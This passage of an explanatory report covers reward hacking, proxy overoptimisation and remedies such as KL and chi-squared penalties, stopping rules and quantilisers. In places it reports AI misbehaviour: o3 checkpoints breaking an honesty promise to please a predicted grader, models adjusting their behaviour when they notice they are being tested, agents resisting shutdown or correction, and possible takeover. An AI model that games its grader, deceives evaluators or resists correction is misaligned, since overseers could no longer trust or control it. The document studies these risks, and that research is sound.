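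Updating the objective works best when early failures are small. After a minor blackout, a utility can restore its safety thresholds and add them to the objective. It can't do this if the first serious failure is permanent, or if the agent can stop people from changing its objective. So designers' success in patching most reward hacking so far is only weak evidence that they can patch the failures of much more capable systems.

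### Gaining from a poor proxy

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, optimised with the right amount of pressure, gives a better average result than the contemporary value. The main condition is that the plans an uninformed agent might choose sometimes differ in how good they really are.

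The agent in this theorem chooses plans at random, but it favours high-scoring ones. It multiplies the starting probability of each plan by

e^(pressure × expected proxy score)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is the same as maximising reward − β × KL divergence, as developers do with language models, with a pressure of 1/β.

Suppose half of all plans are worth 0.6 and score 1, and nearly all the rest are worth 0.4 and score 0. One plan in a million is a disaster, worth −1, but scores 10.

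| Pressure | Chance of a disastrous plan | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 54% | −0.29 |
| 2 | 99% | −0.99 |

A little optimisation pressure mostly shifts the choice from plans worth 0.4 to plans worth 0.6, because disasters are still too rare to matter. But disasters score higher on the proxy, so their probability grows much faster as the pressure increases, and they eventually become the most likely choice.

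Goldilocks' law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. The proof uses a proxy made by shrinking the goal and adding random noise that doesn't systematically favour bad plans. Real proxies can have systematic errors, and a designer with a real proxy doesn't know which pressure is best. The guaranteed gain may also be tiny. Even so, the theorem is a good reason not to treat a poor proxy as worthless.

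### A limit set without knowing the breaking point

Developers can't see a full table like this before they start. At a pressure of 0.8, a hundred trial runs would most likely include no disasters, and the average result would look better than at any lower pressure in the table. If developers then raised the pressure, a disaster would become more likely than not before the pressure had doubled. Maier and colleagues argue that because nobody can locate this breaking point in advance, developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation.

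They give three reasons why training doesn't produce a model that satisfies its objective, contrary to common belief. A network of finite size cannot represent every possible solution, the training data is only a sample of the situations the model will meet, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best settings. The written objective also differs from what the developers want.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that optimisation can become harmful when the discrepancy between measure and goal has a heavier tail than the goal. Developers can't check this condition because they can't write the goal down. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default, because a proxy for human preferences leaves many dimensions unconstrained and the discrepancy can grow along any of them.

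The number of omitted dimensions doesn't determine whether the total error has a heavy tail, though. If each omission adds an independent error with a light tail, the total is larger but still has a light tail. A single heavy-tailed error is enough to give the total a heavy tail, so more omissions do create more opportunities for harm, but this makes the harmful case possible rather than likely. The imperfect training in the first half of their argument also partly weakens the second half, since a training algorithm that stops short of the maximum optimises the proxy less strongly.

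Maier and colleagues add that a wide range of goals would give a capable agent reasons to keep running, gain resources and resist correction, so a failure could become a permanent loss of control. They acknowledge that some writers dispute whether agents will inevitably develop such aims. If agents do develop them, the case for caution is much stronger, because developers could not carry on until the results got worse and then go back.

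The proposal leaves open where the limit should be. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model. But a safety margin has to be measured from the breaking point, and they argue that nobody knows where that is. A limit chosen without this knowledge might be too high to prevent a catastrophe or so low that most of the benefit is lost.

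### Whether trained systems pursue their reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training a system on a reward generally doesn't make it try to maximise that reward. If this is right, all of the above matters less. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

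Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The training algorithm strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. If the robot later works out that the button causes its rewards, it could seize the button and press it. But nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to seek button presses, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to do this.

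Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as clean floors. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people don't generally try to maximise their number of descendants. So selecting for something doesn't always produce an agent that wants it, though this example doesn't show how often it does.

Turner's essay covers algorithms that make actions more likely after they have led to reward, without predicting the reward of future actions. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports a dispute over how far the essay's conclusion extends, in which the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. An agent that predicts the reward of each option and picks the highest certainly pursues reward, or at least its prediction of reward. Language models complicate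 this further because they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner has since accepted that reward optimisers are more likely than the essay suggested, but still doubts that ordinary training will produce one.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that some models act on what they believe will earn reward. This is hard to test because a model that optimises for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that optimises for helping its user whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed.

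Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style its supposed grader preferred, the researchers concluded that the model was putting graders' preferences ahead of users'. They tested the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which group the model had been trained to please every time.

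Højmark and colleagues then tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could succeed only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
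|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty depended almost entirely on what it predicted the grader would favour. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though more strongly in some than in others. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

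These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but they don't show that the late copy was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise let the model complete the task, which earned the supposed reward, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward. One transcript comes closer to showing this: a user asked for an odd number, but the model saw that a grader was rewarding even ones and gave an even one. Højmark and colleagues say they picked this example for illustration, so it doesn't show that the model would do this reliably. The copies also hadn't had the safety training that a released model gets.

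Answering Turner's question does not settle whether a catastrophe would follow. Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies to any fixed objective that contains too little information about the goal, so a robot whose only objective was clean floors could be as dangerous as one whose only objective was its reward. But the system must maximise that objective. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may think about graders in one setting and not in another, which falls well short of pursuing a single objective everywhere.

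Research on how models fail has also raised doubts about whether they pursue anything so consistently. Anthropic measured how much of the error made by several reasoning models in 2025 was random rather than systematic. This share, called *error incoherence*, ranges from 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time to 1 for a model whose errors are entirely random. Incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. If this carried over to far more capable systems, their failures might look more like accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

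Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper is weak evidence for its conclusion. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish this conclusion, and that questions taking longer to answer may differ in other ways, such as being harder. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. A chess player who loses only through occasional random blunders would score close to 1 for incoherence in the technical sense, despite trying to win every game.

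### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them.

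Paul Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. By Patel's account, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Testing may not reveal the problem. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that AI systems can notice that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

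These numbers are Christiano's judgement, not a calculation. He knows the training methods unusually well, but other researchers disagree considerably about how likely such a catastrophe is. His estimate of the risk also depends on both how likely a superintelligence is to be built and how likely it would be to take over. If only a superintelligence could take over, a risk above 10% and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply a more than 30% chance that one built in the next year at full speed would take over. Someone could accept his timeline and still think that figure far too high. Marklund and colleagues' theorem gives it some support, but only if the superintelligence maximises a fixed objective that contains too little information about what people want.

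## Ways to limit optimisation or correct the objective

Developers who cannot write down what they want can still limit how far a system pursues the objective they did write down, or improve that objective as they learn more. The Goldilocks theorem of Marklund and colleagues shows that the right amount of optimisation brings a gain, but not how to find that amount. There are several methods for finding it, but each works only if its users already know something about the goal.

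### Penalising distance from the starting model

Developers use a KL penalty in training because they hope the reward model is fairly accurate for answers like the ones it learned from. If it is, a language model that stays close to those answers shouldn't run into large errors.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this hope can fail if the errors have a heavy tail. In that case some policies earn as much reward as one likes, hardly differ from the base model, and produce no more real value than it does. (A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a trained language model is one.)

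Suppose a base model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. For some large t, a new policy copies the base model, except that it raises the probability of scoring above t to 10/t. Its average reward is about 15 points higher than the base model's, however large t is.

| Extreme answers score above | Share of answers that are extreme | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 |
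| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

As the policy gets the same 15 points from ever rarer answers with more extreme scores, its KL divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero. If those scores are pure error, the policy is no better than the base model. If scores instead followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, a 15-point rise would require a KL divergence of at least 150.

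Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the goal without limit when the goal and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the goal has no upper limit.

Their tests on two reward models mostly found light tails, although the scores for random strings of text were ambiguous in one case. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. The best text they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. For that model, at least, the policies in the table don't seem to be available.

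The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together. Capping the reward would also rule out a heavy tail, but that isn't enough to prevent overoptimisation. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, gold scores still fell even though rubric scores can't exceed 100%.

A KL penalty also does nothing about the direction in which the reward pushes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part:

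reward = α × true acceptability + (1 − α) × spurious appeal.

Training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), so it amplifies both parts of the reward. Suppose α is 0.4 and the base model gives an acceptable answer half the time and an unacceptable but appealing one the other half. The acceptable answer gets a reward of 0.4 and the appealing one 0.6. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the share of acceptable answers falls from 50% to 45%. With a weak one (β = 0.1), it falls to 12%. No value of β improves the model, so the best choice is not to train on this reward. Aouad and colleagues propose letting the KL budget grow with the amount of preference data, but that doesn't help if more data leaves the spurious part in place.

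### A penalty that grows faster

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) count a proxy reward as reasonable if it correlates positively with the goal across the situations and actions that arise under a base policy. They call it an *r-correlated proxy*, where r is the correlation. The proxy may differ from the goal by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy that optimises the proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy does. This is an actual loss in Neth's sense, with the base policy as the status quo.

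One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps motorway traffic flowing freely but leaves people stuck on the ramps indefinitely.

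Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a penalty on unusual behaviour should prevent this. Laidlaw and colleagues replace KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*, written χ². To calculate it, take everything the new policy does, work out how many times likelier each thing is than it was under the base policy, average those ratios and subtract 1. They prove that

gain in goal ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

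with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy.

The formula's guarantee is useful only for fairly modest changes in behaviour. Suppose that r is 0.6, and that half of the base policy's actions score one standard deviation above average on the proxy and half score one below. A policy that takes only the high-scoring actions takes each of them twice as often, so χ² is 1. The proxy rises by one standard deviation, and the formula guarantees that the goal rises by at least (1 − 0.8) / 0.6, or about 0.33 standard deviations. Suppose instead that a policy always takes an action that the base policy takes 1% of the time, and that this action scores 3 standard deviations above average. Then χ² is 99, and the formula allows the goal to fall by more than 8 standard deviations.

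It also requires that the new policy never do anything the base policy never does. When this holds, a χ² penalty prevents the exploit that KL divergence allows. As the KL divergence in the earlier table falls from 1.06 to 0.0003, √χ² rises from 100 to 10,000, so the penalty is largest for the policies with the most extreme answers. This works for any reward with a finite variance, because the average reward can't rise by more than its standard deviation times √χ².

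Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise a policy for reaching different situations from the base policy. Developers usually compare what two policies do in each situation, but small differences in action can add up when an agent acts over many steps. In a simulator of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy but led to very different blood sugar levels. For a chatbot that answers a single question, the two comparisons are the same.

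The table shows how well each kind of training achieved the goal, where higher is better. The figures for traffic and blood sugar are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the goal itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
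| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than the base policy. The χ² penalty turned these losses into gains, achieving more than 80% of the attainable improvement in the traffic and blood sugar tasks. In the pandemic simulator it achieved only about 11%. The proxy there omits the political damage from lockdowns, and penalising unusual behaviour doesn't add that damage to the objective. For the language model, the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between training runs.

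These results also use the best of the penalty strengths tried, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified by measuring the goal. Someone who can't measure the goal would have to guess, although the χ² penalty worked reasonably well over a wider range of strengths.

### Stopping before the goal can fall

Developers can also keep the objective unchanged and stop training early. If they have a gold judge, they can stop when the score it gives peaks. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true goal.

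In their geometric argument, each policy is a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction without leaving the solid.

Suppose the goal's direction is 30° away from the proxy's. At first the optimiser moves in the proxy's direction, and the goal must rise too, because the angle is less than 90°. Then the optimiser reaches a face of the gem and has to slide along it. If this face turns the path 50° from the proxy's direction, the path could be up to 80° from the goal's direction, and at 80° the goal still rises, but slowly. If a later face turns the path 70° from the proxy's direction, the path could be 100° from the goal's, in which case the goal falls.

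The developers don't know the goal's direction, but they can see how fast the proxy is rising. Along a path at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its free rate. If the angle between proxy and goal is θ, the goal could be falling once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which happens when cos φ is less than sin θ. So the rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its free rate. If θ is 30°, the threshold is 50% of the free rate, so the optimiser would continue along the 50° face, where the proxy rises at 64%, and stop at the 70° face, where it rises at 34%.

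Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance when optimising a proxy will start to lower the goal. The rule therefore stops before the earliest point at which this could happen, given θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents any fall in the goal, provided θ is not an underestimate. If the optimiser behaves less smoothly than the theory assumes, the rule may stop it too soon, but the goal still will not fall.

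The rule can sacrifice a lot of reward. The goal might lie on the other side of the proxy, in which case the 70° face would be only 40° from the goal's direction and well worth following. In the paper's simulations of small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward on average, depending on the environment. Without the rule, a decline occurred in only 19.3% of runs. In most of the others, stopping early could only lose reward.

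The developers also have to know θ, which they might estimate by asking experts to evaluate some behaviour directly. If they believe θ is 10° when it is really 30°, they will stop too late, and the rule may protect them no better than ordinary training would.

### Aiming for enough

A *satisficer* looks for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. A shopkeeper might accept any supplier who delivers on time for under £500. This removes the pressure to go to extremes but doesn't rule them out, because a satisficer finds every option above the threshold equally acceptable, including the one a maximiser would choose. It could even decide that the surest way to get a good enough result is to build a maximiser.

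*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that is given an acceptable range for several measures at once, called an *aspiration*. In the paper's example, the agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most €1 each. The agent never combines the measures into one score, so it has no reason to buy a thousand oranges or bargain the price down to zero.

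Before acting, the agent works out which average results each action leaves possible. It then chooses actions, and target ranges for later steps, so that the average result falls within the aspiration. Dima and colleagues prove that this always works if the aspiration is achievable at the start. Many courses of action usually satisfy the aspiration, so the agent can favour cautious ones.

The guarantee covers only the average. Suppose the agent's first stop yields two or six oranges, with equal chance. It could then buy eight more in the first case and four in the second, for a total of ten each time. But it could also buy six more in both cases and end up with eight or twelve, which still averages ten. This variation hardly matters for fruit, but it might for the dose of a drug.

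The agent also needs an accurate model of its environment, including the probability of every possible consequence of each action. An aspiration protects only the things it is defined over, so an agent with a modest target might still do something drastic to make sure of reaching it, such as disabling anyone who could interfere, unless its instructions or safety criteria exclude that.

### Sampling from the best of what people do

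The *quantiliser*, designed by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, deals with extremes by choosing from a trusted distribution of actions, such as one describing what a competent person would do in the same situation. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement of the work by MIRI, the research institute that employed Taylor.

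Keeping only the top fraction q makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under that distribution.

Suppose one human action in a thousand causes a disaster with a harm of 1, so the expected harm is 0.001. If q is 0.01, the quantiliser chooses at random from the top-scoring 1% of actions. In the worst case, that 1% includes every disastrous action, so disasters make up one in ten of the quantiliser's options and the expected harm is 0.1. A maximiser would choose a disaster every time if one had the top score.

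The table shows the benefits and risks of a smaller q if proxy scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Expected harm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible harm by ten and raises the score by less than the previous cut did. Taylor proved that no other method gets a higher score for the same limit on harm.

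A quantiliser controls rare disasters better than a penalty on distance from the trusted distribution does. If the trusted distribution chooses a disastrous action 0.1% of the time, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 chooses it at most 10% of the time, because it can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 100. The quantiliser's KL divergence from the trusted distribution is 4.6, but a policy limited only to that KL divergence could choose the disaster about 75% of the time. Its χ² divergence is 99, and a policy limited only to that χ² divergence could choose the disaster about 32% of the time.

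Something close to a quantiliser is fairly easy to build. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a generative model conditioned on something suitable, such as a high score. Best-of-N selection, which developers already use, gives nearly the same protection. Choosing the best of 100 answers makes no answer more than 100 times as likely, so a disastrous answer that the language model writes once in a thousand tries is chosen at most 9.5% of the time.

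The bound applies to a single decision. Suppose a quantiliser with q = 0.5 makes 20 decisions in a row. Each decision can double the probability of an action, so 20 decisions can make a sequence of actions about a million times as likely as it would be for a person. The probability of a disaster that requires 20 ordinary-looking steps could rise from one in a million to nearly certain. Choosing among whole plans instead of single steps restores the bound, but then the quantiliser needs whole plans that are already good.

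*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines another of the bound's assumptions, that the trusted distribution contains little hidden harm, meaning harm the proxy leaves out. But people's actions may also have hidden benefits. Suppose half of them have a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden harm of 100. The average is zero, so the distribution looks safe, but the top 1% by proxy score could all come from the harmful half.

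Carey proves that quantilising gives the best guarantee if hidden benefits have an upper limit and hidden harms don't. If hidden harms have a limit and hidden benefits don't, either imitating people or maximising the proxy gives a better guarantee than quantilising. If neither has a limit, only pure imitation gives any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple games, using recordings of people playing them. In one, the agent had to make a one-legged robot hop forward, and the proxy rewarded leaning forward. An agent trained to maximise this proxy leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers did better than the maximising agents in all three games. But only one quantiliser, with q set to 0.01 in the robot game, clearly beat an agent that imitated the recordings. In the other two games, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's summary that quantilising outperformed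 the baselines therefore overstates the results.

A shortage of good examples may be part of the reason. The pinball game had 380 recordings, so a quantiliser with q at 0.01 had about four to learn from, compared with about 38 of the hopping robot's 3,835. Pinball was also the only game that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well the guarantee predicts results.

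### Using several reward models or planning for the worst

Developers can also try to make the proxy itself harder to exploit, for instance by training several reward models (an *ensemble*) and averaging their scores or using the lowest. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model will then score badly with the others.

Averaging an ensemble reduces only the errors that its members don't share. Suppose each model's errors have a variance of 1, half of which comes from a mistake they all make, such as overrating long answers. Averaging five models cuts the variance to 0.6, and averaging a thousand cuts it to about 0.5. Neth similarly argues that adding more measures won't protect a feature that nobody can measure.

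Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compared an ensemble with a method that plans for the worst. They borrow Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and consider every possible goal that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy. They then train the policy to do as well as possible on whichever of these goals it serves worst. For any policy, the goal must rise by at least

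r × gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²),

again in standard deviations. This is the strongest guarantee that r alone can support. In the earlier example, where the policy took only the better-scoring half of the base policy's actions, Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guaranteed a gain of 0.33. This one guarantees 0.6, which is the actual gain.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic, pandemic, blood sugar and language-model tasks and a small grid world. Their policies had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and did about as well on the actual goals. The older method was weaker partly because the network that estimates how unusual a policy's behaviour is got too little training, so policies reached situations that the base policy never did. Training that network for longer reduced the problem.

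The ensemble was tested only on the language-model task, where it improved the goal slightly over the base policy and had lower worst-case results than the paper's own method. The worst-case comparison favours the paper's method, which optimises for the worst case. The small gain on the actual goal is better evidence that an ensemble is not enough by itself.

Planning for the worst can make a system too cautious, because some of the goals it guards against are absurd. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version limited to goals made from a known list of features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. It also shows which weights would hurt the policy most, so designers can see where their proxy is weakest. But much of its advantage disappeared when the researchers tested it on goals that included features not on the list.

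Choosing r is also difficult. Liu and colleagues trained policies with several values of r and kept the value whose policy had the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. This method avoids looking at the goal, but r is supposed to describe how closely the proxy follows the goal, and tests against imaginary goals can't reveal that. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r yet.

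### Changing the proxy along the way

More feedback could reduce the uncertainty that the stopping rule allows for. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the rule to decide when to ask for it. In the earlier example, the optimiser stopped at the 70° face because the goal might have been 30° away from the proxy. If people's answers show that the angle is at most 10°, the threshold falls from 50% to 17%, and the optimiser can safely continue along that face, where the proxy is still rising at 34% of its free rate. If the optimiser asks only when the rule would stop it, people don't have to answer questions that make no difference to its next step, although Karwowski and colleagues explored the idea only briefly.

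Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing which features the proxy covers. For each feature, they calculate how much better the goal would be met if that feature got slightly more of the budget. The proxy then covers the features with the largest and smallest gains, while everything else stays fixed. The choice of features changes as the world changes.

Suppose a town has happiness at 4, beauty at 2 and knowledge at 3. The goal is to maximise their sum, and each feature costs 2 to the power of its level, so the town spends 16, 4 and 8. A little more spending would raise beauty the most and happiness the least, so the town optimises those two together and leaves knowledge alone. It ends up spending 10 each on happiness and beauty, and the total rises from 9 to 9.64. More spending would now raise knowledge the most, so the town trades it off against happiness and reaches 9.66. Repeating this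 process brings the total closer to the maximum of 9.67.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the rule leads to the best attainable state under their compactness condition. Neth objects that the rule requires the same measurements that were missing when the proxy was chosen, and that made a proxy necessary. The town has to measure every feature, since any of them may enter the proxy at some point, and know how much each contributes to the goal. It also has to keep knowledge at 3 while it adjusts the other two, which is hard if it can't measure knowledge. A town that could do all this could maximise the sum directly. Neth's objections to compactness also apply to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result.

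Neth still accepts the general idea that a proxy that works well near the present state may fail further away, and that people can sometimes avoid the failure by replacing the proxy in time.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own proposal requires less knowledge. People should optimise the best proxy they have, stop if they start doing worse on the goal itself, then look for a better proxy and start again. They only need to tell whether things are getting better or worse, not to measure the goal.

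OpenAI did roughly this when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. The strategy stops a decline once people notice it, but it doesn't guarantee the best outcome or even an improvement, since performance on the real goal may fall from the start.

It may take time to notice that value has started to fall. Suppose a department rewards publications, and the value of its research, out of 100, starts at 60 and is then 66, 70, 72, 72, 70, 66 and 60 over the next seven years. If the department could see the value as it changed, it would stop the rewards in year 5, at 70. But if it takes two years to tell how good a piece of research is, the department first sees the decline in year 7, when the value is already back at 60.

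The cause of a decline may also be unclear. A hospital whose waiting-time target is saving lives might see deaths rise during a bad flu season and abandon the target. Better medicines might also hide the harm a target is doing. Neth's model leaves out such outside influences, and separating them from a proxy's effects may require a comparison group, which English hospitals lacked.

Stopping can be difficult even when the cause is clear. An institution may have legal or contractual reasons to keep using a failing measure. An AI system may resist being switched off, and Neth notes some evidence of this in current language models, although it is uncertain how much is role-play. He argues that getting AI systems to accept shutdown is still probably easier than writing a perfect proxy for every situation. But stopping will come too late if a system conceals the decline or if the first visible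 decline is a permanent loss of control.

### What people must already know

The methods differ most in what they ask of their users.

| Method | What its users must know |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | A base model with acceptable behaviour, and that errors have light tails and don't depend on quality |
| χ² penalty, or planning for the worst | A base policy with acceptable behaviour, and how closely the proxy follows the goal under it |
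| Stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues | The largest possible angle between the proxy and the goal |
| Aspirations | How the environment works, and an acceptable range for everything that matters |
| Quantiliser | A trusted distribution with little hidden harm, and a limit on hidden benefits |
| Ensemble | Several reward models that make different mistakes |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule | The level of every feature, and how much each adds to the goal |
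| Stopping when things get worse | Whether the goal is falling, and why, while there is still time to act |

Developers of language models usually have a base model whose behaviour they can inspect, so the penalties and the quantiliser are the easiest to use today. These methods protect people by keeping a system close to familiar behaviour, which also limits what it can achieve. If a scientist would think of a working cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser would need a q of about a billionth to choose that cure reliably. The bound on harm would then be useless unless disasters were much rarer than the cure among the scientist's ideas.

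Monitoring suits unfamiliar tasks better because it doesn't depend on anyone having done them before, and limits on optimisation can make up for some of its delay. If the department raised its publication count half as fast, its research would take twice as long to go through the same changes. It would fall to 70 in year 10 instead of year 5. The department would notice two years later, in year 12, and stop with its research at 66 instead of 60.

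## Treating metrics as instruments rather than goals

People can stop optimising a number when things get worse only if they still distinguish the number from what they wanted it for. A department that has come to equate good research with a high publication count won't notice its research getting worse while the count is rising. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) explains how people lose this distinction and how they can use a number without losing it.

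### When the number becomes the aim

One of Nguyen's relatives went on a long European holiday with two old friends, hoping for museums, operas and long dinners. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but followed the step count because it was clearer than anything competing with it.

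He calls this *value capture*, and it has three conditions:

1. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit version of one of those values, usually a simplified or numerical one.
3. They take over that version as it stands, and it dominates their decisions in that part of life.

The third condition excludes from value capture someone who weighs a ranking against other things, or who learns to love jazz from a friend and then develops their own taste. But value capture can be voluntary, as it is for many people who buy a Fitbit to make themselves walk.

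People can also chase a number without letting it replace their own values. Nguyen's main case comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the law school rankings in the magazine *US News & World Report*. American law schools used to have different missions, such as legal research, corporate law or serving poor communities nearby. The ranking depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs, so a school got no credit for helping its neighbours. Schools that kept to such a mission fell in the ranking and quickly lost donations and applicants. According to Espeland and Sauder, most schools gave up their original missions. A dean who thought the ranking was nonsense could still make this change, and would presumably reverse it if the ranking disappeared.

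The students seem to have changed more deeply. Choosing between schools with different missions used to make applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. In the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder studied, most applicants now seemed to want the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one. Some had a practical reason, because employers also look at rank, but Nguyen concludes that the majority cared about rank itself.

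Online discussions are limited evidence for this, since an applicant who writes that she wants the top school may want the rank itself or the job it could lead to. A better test would be to offer her a lower-ranked school with the same job prospects, teaching and cost. If she only wanted what the rank could get her, she would have no reason to prefer the top school.

Incentives explain less in the case of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry reports that the committee behind it called the ranking a gross oversimplification and published a long report with it on how complicated quality of life is. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to climb the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. Nguyen counts this as the capture of whole governments. Ministers may also have had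 an incentive in the prestige of a high rank. Either way, the committee's warnings did little to stop people treating the ranking as a target.

Capture can leave people's stated values unchanged. An academic may still say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her articles by its citations and the rank of the journal, and then write more articles like the successful ones. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, because the number determines how she applies her values. Researchers would miss it if they only surveyed academics about what they valued. They would have to look at the academics' choices, such as whether they drop projects they think important because no highly ranked journal would publish them.

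Nguyen had a similar experience with philosophy's rankings. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, nobody told him to care about them, but everyone around him talked in those terms. After ten years he was so bored by his own writing that he nearly left the profession. He then stopped following the metrics and worked on what made him curious.

### What a ready-made aim costs

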